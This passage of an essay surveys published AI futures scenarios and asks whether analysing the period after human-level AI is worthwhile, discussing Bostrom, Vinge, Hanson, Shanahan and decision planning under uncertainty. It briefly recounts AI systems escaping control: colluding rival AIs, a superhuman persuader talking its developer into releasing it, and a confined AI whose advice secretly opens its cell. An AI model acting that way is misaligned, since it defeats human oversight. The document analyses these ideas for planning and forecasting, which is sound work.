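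Hanson has long objected to the first two steps. He expects AI progress to come from many modest improvements spread across many organisations that trade with and learn from one another, so that no single project outgrows the rest of the world. The record so far partly supports him, because the leading companies have stayed within months of each other. His case would be weaker if AI began doing most of the research in secret, as in *AI 2027*.

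Bostrom makes a strong case that a large gap in intelligence would bring a large gap in power. His case for a single winner is weaker, because the winner would have to advance faster than rivals could follow and be able to use its advantage almost at once.

### A single power without a single winner

Bostrom calls a world with one decision-making body at the top a singleton. A decisive advantage is one way to create one, but in both endings of *AI 2027* and in the Loss of Control ending, a bargain between rival AIs creates it.

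In *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AIs design a system called Consensus-1 to enforce their agreement. Each country gradually replaces its chips with ones that can run only that system. If one side tried to back out after replacing 30 per cent of its chips, it would have to fight that part of its own infrastructure as well as the other country. Neither side would have to trust the other, but each would need to check that the other was replacing its chips.

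Kokotajlo and colleagues think such an agreement would be easy to write into an AI once researchers knew how to align superintelligence. A version using human-level AI is conceivable, because millions of AIs that reliably obeyed a treaty could inspect laboratories and report violations even if none was a genius. The hard part would be getting two hostile governments to accept them. Once both governments had, the arrangement could be as hard to displace as the surveillance state in Orwell's *1984*. Superintelligence makes a permanent world power easier to establish, but the AIs' reliable obedience may matter more to keeping it in place.

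### Mature technology and superhuman persuasion

Superintelligence would also shorten the time to technological maturity, Bostrom's term for having nearly all the feasible productive power and control over nature. In the slowdown ending, fusion power, quantum computers and cures for many diseases are spreading by 2029. A robot economy that doubled in about a year would grow about 20 times as fast as the present economy.

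Copied workers might produce similar growth, though smarter minds would add better designs. If an outcome depends on eventually reaching mature technology, a civilisation of human-level minds might get there in a few centuries. But some of the inventions needed may require ideas that no human-level mind could have, in which case that civilisation would never get there.

Persuasion seems to add less. In Take-off, an AI called Pantheon tailors its arguments to each listener, so a sceptical mathematician might get a proof that uses a favourite technique. It later persuades its developer's chief executive to release it to the public. Kokotajlo and colleagues are not sure that even a superintelligence could talk an ordinary person into anything, and they wrote their story so that it does not depend on this. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right to doubt that AI will ever be much more persuasive than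 trained people, stories that rely on superhuman persuasion are less plausible, even if superintelligence is achievable.

### Enhanced people in place of AI

None of these scenarios depends on people with abilities far beyond today's human range. Three of Tegmark's outcomes include cyborgs, but the two utopias would work equally well if the cyborgs were no smarter than people today, and the Gatekeeper fails for other reasons. *AI 2027* comes closest to biological redesign after humanity's death, when the AIs keep bioengineered human-like creatures, but these are diminished rather than enhanced, and are to people "what corgis are to wolves".

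Without superintelligence, greatly enhanced people might still fill some of its roles. A family of brilliant rulers might govern as a Benevolent Dictator, though it could not watch everyone at once as the Protector God does. A decisive advantage would be harder to get, because other countries would have decades to notice and copy the programme while the enhanced children grew up, and nobody could copy an enhanced adult or run one at 50 times normal speed. However, enhanced people might work out how to build superintelligent AI where everyone else had failed, which would make the scenarios that need it possible again.

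### Missing futures

All three sets contain little about what a long period of cheap, human-level AI, such as thirty years, would be like. The main stories from the Centre for Future Generations end between 2028 and 2032, apart from an epilogue that runs to 2196, and *AI 2027* reaches superintelligence within about half a year. The British government's updated set, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, combines six uncertainties into five futures but goes only to 2030.

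The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios also exclude some relevant cases. Its team ruled out an arms race in which AI had not begun to automate AI research, because it thought governments would probably not treat such AI as a national security priority. Yet countries might well compete over drones, surveillance and cheap labour even if AI never improved itself. The team also left out futures in which powerful open models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered these plausible but less useful to policymakers.

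None of the sets has a separate scenario for gradual disempowerment, in which institutions slowly stop serving people without any AI rebelling. Silicon Blackmail and The Cognitive Revolution come close. The scenarios also barely mention most of the world's countries. In *AI 2027*, the Middle East, Africa and South America mainly watch as they become less relevant.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's team wants a verified slowdown, in which companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and openly. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the team's later scenario of such a slowdown, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. Only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, years before superintelligence.

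## Whether analysing scenarios has a point with or without large gains

Most of the published scenarios could happen at least in part without superintelligence, but that alone does not make them worth studying. The argument under test rests on the premise that analysing the period after human-level AI is worthwhile only if that period would differ greatly from the present. An opposite worry is that nobody could foresee such large changes. If both were right, analysis would be pointless with or without large gains in intelligence, because the period would be either too much like the present to be worth studying or too different to foresee.

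### Modest changes that call for preparation

Governments prepare for many events that would leave most of daily life unchanged. Sarma and colleagues think an attack like that of 11 September 2001 requires comprehensive planning even if officials consider it unlikely.

Suppose AI takes over a tenth of a country's office work within ten years and then stops improving. Most people would keep their jobs, and a visitor might notice little difference. But a finance ministry that relies on income tax would need to find other revenue, and a student about to start a four-year accountancy course would want to know which tasks AI would take over.

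Analysing scenarios is worthwhile if it could help someone make a better decision, and the size of the coming change is a poor guide to whether it could. If astronomers discovered that radiation from a nearby star would sterilise the Earth next week, the change would be total, but there would be nothing to plan. Premise 1 is therefore false, however capable machines become.

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge uses "the Singularity" to mean the arrival of minds that surpass people in every intellectual and creative respect, which need not involve anything becoming infinite. He considers long-term thinking impractical if the Singularity happens, but thinks planning more than fifty years ahead could have great practical importance if it doesn't.

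Vinge imagines that programmers never learn to make full use of more powerful computers. Large software projects fail spectacularly, demand for better chips disappears, and people call the period the Age of Failed Dreams. He then sketches three long-term futures: a return to the danger of nuclear war, a golden age with a high standard of living for everyone, and a repeating cycle of collapse and recovery. He finds the cycle much more plausible than the golden age. His main practical advice for a world in which machines never surpass people is to make reaching orbit at least ten times cheaper, so that people can found self-sufficient settlements away from Earth.

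### Vinge's wall across the future

Vinge had been less interested in that world in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he expected it to have only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Most of the essay is about what happens if superhuman minds do arrive, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. His case that nobody can see past that point runs roughly as follows:

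1. Technology will produce minds far more intelligent than people.
2. Those minds will then drive events, including the creation of still more intelligent minds.
3. Anyone who could predict exactly what a more intelligent mind would do would be just as intelligent.
4. So people cannot predict exactly what such minds will do.

Therefore people cannot foresee what the world will be like once such minds exist.

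Vinge supports this mostly with analogies. Natural selection tests solutions on living animals, while people can test them in their heads, often thousands of times faster. He thinks minds that ran such simulations faster still would be as far ahead of us as we are of other animals. He also says science-fiction writers had already met "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations became unknowable within decades. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, Vinge once submitted something like a story about the first person with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

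The argument for a wall applies only to some futures. Vinge separates "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He asks whether a dog's mind run at high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years. But he readily reasons about the weak kind. To show why an AI would be hard to confine, he imagines a person locked up by captors who think a million times more slowly. With years to think, the prisoner could come up with helpful advice that also happened to open the door. Even if the argument is sound, we can still analyse an economy of copied workers or a coup carried out with obedient AI, since neither requires minds of superhuman quality.

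Critics challenged Vinge's stronger claim in 1998. Robin Hanson argued that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but in his replies he reduced it to the view that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". The milder claim is plausible, but scenarios are still worth analysing if we expect larger errors.

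### Predicting the result without the moves

The weak point in Vinge's argument is the step from being unable to predict what smarter minds will do to being unable to predict what the world will be like. For example, the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its moves, because otherwise they could have played as well as it did. But they knew it would try to win, and had good reason to expect it to beat most opponents.

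*Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal move. If there are twenty and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each 5 per cent. RandomBlue then chooses its moves at random, using your probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both players, but you expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but probably good for a reason you missed if Deep Blue does.

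*Belief in Intelligence*, an essay about what we expect when we call someone intelligent, gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. For that, you have to know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, can plan a route and knows the city. If your friend secretly wanted you to miss the flight, they would use the same skill to take you somewhere else just as reliably.

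The rules of chess determine a player's goal, but nothing similar determines what a superintelligence would want, and developers do not yet know how to give an AI exactly the goals they choose. The chess example therefore supports only conditional predictions. For example, if a superintelligence wanted to preserve humanity, it would probably succeed. Tegmark's scenarios also depend on what the AI wants. His Benevolent Dictator and his Conquerors may be equally intelligent, but they have different goals.

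We can infer a little about a superintelligence without knowing its goal. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of finding a huge alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could tell that it was collecting and moving energy without knowing what the energy was for. Almost any ambitious goal takes energy, so we can expect a superintelligence to seek it.

Physical limits also apply to every mind. AI Impacts calculates that no intelligence could predict the path of a pinball for more than twelve bounces. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it could cure ageing or restore the climate. These points are true but don't help a planner much, since an AI with such limits may still be able to take over a government.

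Even if the wall exists, the years before it can be studied, and there could be many of them if large gains come slowly or governments delay them. Vinge's 1993 essay describes some of what to expect, including the automation of higher and higher levels of work. He compares the Singularity to an avalanche and says that the people who set it off can choose some of the starting conditions. That choice is useful only if they can roughly predict how it will affect the result, and an opaque wall would not allow that much foresight. By 1998 he was writing that if the transition is gradual, speculating about superhuman minds is "a matter of life and death".

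### Whether we have the right concepts

Predictions about how a superintelligence would pursue its goals assume that it has something we would recognise as a goal. Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, asks whether we can describe such a mind intelligibly without our own values and concepts distorting the description. He begins with Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it, because understanding depends on a shared way of life. Popular stories mostly portray superintelligence as either benevolent or psychopathic, and Shanahan thinks both portrayals owe a lot to the values of modern Western society.

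Shanahan's own answer is a qualified yes, and he offers one example. People can distinguish how things seem from how they are, so they can wonder whether everything they experience is an illusion. Descartes concluded that he could be certain only of himself thinking, and philosophers have argued ever since about how this inner self relates to the outside world. Shanahan suspects that people cannot escape the puzzle because evolution shaped their brains to protect a single body and a single continuing self. A society of AIs that regularly split and merged would have no lasting selves to protect, so its members might lose interest in the puzzle and in their own survival.

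Shanahan calls such a mind "post-reflective" and suggests that it might have no wish to reproduce or improve itself. An intelligence explosion could then end soon after it began, because of what Chalmers calls a motivational defeater. Shanahan offers this to widen the discussion, not as a forecast. He doubts that we have the concepts to understand all the alternatives.

He also allows that a human-level AI might become post-reflective, because what matters is that it has no biological heritage. If minds are unpredictable because they are unlike ours, not because they are smarter, then human-level AI could surprise us in the same way as superintelligence. Anyone who gave up on analysing superintelligence for this reason would also have to be less confident about the economy of copied workers, at least if the workers were not copies of people.

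Hal Finney gave a partial answer in an email-list debate about Vinge's ideas (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He pointed out that insects understand nothing about people, yet butterflies avoid us, and lice and cockroaches live very well alongside us. Their instincts predict the few parts of human behaviour that matter to them. People might similarly predict something about a superintelligence without understanding its thoughts. But insects evolved their instincts over countless generations in which those that got it wrong died, and people would have no such history with a superintelligence to learn from.

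### Planning before anyone knows what is achievable

Sarma and colleagues observe that defence planners prepare for a crisis without first agreeing on how likely it is, and recommend using AI forecasts the same way, to choose which futures to prepare for.

An example with invented numbers shows how uncertainty about large gains affects such a choice. A government can afford only one of two plans. Plan A is a worldwide system for monitoring AI chips, designed to control superintelligence. It is worth 100 if large gains in intelligence are achievable and nothing if they are not. Plan B provides income and retraining for people who lose their jobs to human-level AI, and it is worth 40 either way.

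If the probability that large gains are achievable is p, plan A is worth 100 × p on average, so it is the better choice once p exceeds 40 per cent. At 50 per cent it is worth 50, against 40 for plan B. If the government could learn the answer before choosing, it would pick plan A half the time and plan B the other half, for an average of

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70

Learning the answer first is therefore worth 20. The table gives the same calculation for other probabilities.

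| Probability that large gains are achievable | Plan A | Plan B | Learning the answer first | Benefit of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 40 | 46 | 6 |
| 40% | 40 | 40 | 64 | 24 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 70 | 20 |
| 90% | 90 | 40 | 94 | 4 |

Whether large gains are achievable determines which plan is better, but the government needs a plan in either case. It also has to study both possibilities to estimate what each plan is worth. If it accepted that a world without large gains is not worth analysing, and so assumed that plan B would achieve nothing there, plan A would seem better at every probability. With a 10 per cent chance of large gains, the government would then choose a plan worth 10 over one worth 40. If it accepted Vinge's argument instead, it would have no basis for valuing plan A at 100 or any other figure.

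Waiting for the answer can make both plans less valuable. At 50 per cent, if the delay reduced their value by more than 29 per cent, the average of 70 would fall below 50 and the government would do better to start plan A at once. The answer may also come too late, because the clearest proof that large gains are achievable would be a superintelligence, and by then a monitoring system might be useless. Proof that they are not achievable might never come, since no one could tell a permanent plateau from a long pause.

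Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which observations should trigger a change of plan. Their examples include AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Such triggers need careful wording. The 46 per cent success rate of OpenAI's agents, for example, covers only short tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it doesn't show that AI is close to automating half of AI research.

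Preparing for a single best guess is especially risky when growth is fast. Genewein and colleagues warn that the margins of error then widen so quickly that a median forecast may be of little use for making decisions. For example, if effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would multiply by 100,000 in five years. At fivefold a year it would multiply by 3,125, and at twentyfold by 3.2 million, so a plan based only on the middle figure would be off by a factor of 32 in either case.

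### Why detail is persuasive

Adding detail to a scenario usually makes it more convincing, but it also makes the scenario less probable. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The last term cannot exceed 1, so both events together can never be more likely than A alone. Suppose a story has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely if the earlier ones have happened. A reader who checks them one by one will find every step believable, but the whole story has only an 11 per cent chance of coming true.

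The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the name "conjunction fallacy" to the mistake of rating a fuller story as more likely than a shorter version of it. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

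Letting AI make the judgement does not reliably fix this. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on 30 such problems, 500 times each, and it chose the wrong answer 54 per cent of the time. It was always right on eleven and always wrong on nine. On two others, it went from always wrong to always right when the researchers changed the order of the answers. One model's results may not apply to others, but they are a reason to test any AI before relying on it to rank scenarios.

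Researchers have begun to use AI in place of panels of human experts. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) lists weaknesses in who takes part in human panels, how the experts reach decisions and how they turn stories into numbers. It is often hard to trace why a panel made a particular choice. The paper tries out a simulated panel on Germany's energy transition to 2050. This panel leaves a record of the value judgements behind its choices, which makes mistakes easier to find, but it may still favour whichever story has the most detail.

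It is safer to assign probabilities to broad outcomes and use scenarios as examples of how they might happen. People losing control of AI in some way must be at least as likely as their losing it through a secret deal between American and Chinese AIs, as in *AI 2027*. The details are still useful for preparation, because a scenario that specifies who has to act and how many weeks they have can reveal a gap that a general warning would not reveal.

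### Whether scenarios improve decisions

Some researchers are confident that scenarios help. *PolicyPad* (2025), a paper about designing rules for AI models, points to the case studies that law, medical and business schools use to sharpen their students' judgement. But many of those cases are real, so a teacher can tell the class how they turned out, which nobody can do for a scenario set in 2035.

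Sarma and colleagues report that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a forecast seldom shows what difference a decision would make. For example, an official who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance still does not know whether a new law would lower it. They also say that, in practice, planning for difficult scenarios often produces tools that work well in easier ones. Both claims are practitioners' judgements rather than findings from comparing people who used scenarios with people who did not.

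Vinge values scenarios partly because they suggest signs to watch for, and one of his signs has since appeared. In his 1998 replies, he described a future without a Singularity, in which each tenfold improvement in hardware makes software better by only a fixed amount. He would bet on that future if programmers kept building software by conventional engineering. He expected superhuman minds if they turned to less predictable methods resembling biology, and he thought that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in biological terms. Fourteen years later, a neural network, which learns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Vinge's guess was good, but he made many guesses, and it is easy to pick out a good one with hindsight.

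In 2007 he explained why better evidence is hard to get. One person cannot learn from experience which diet is healthiest, but doctors can learn it by following thousands of people for decades, as they have in Framingham, Massachusetts. Humanity has only one history, so no one will be able to compare a world that prepared for human-level AI with one that did not. Smaller tests are possible. A government could give scenarios to a randomly chosen half of its planning teams and check a few years later which half had better prepared for what happened.
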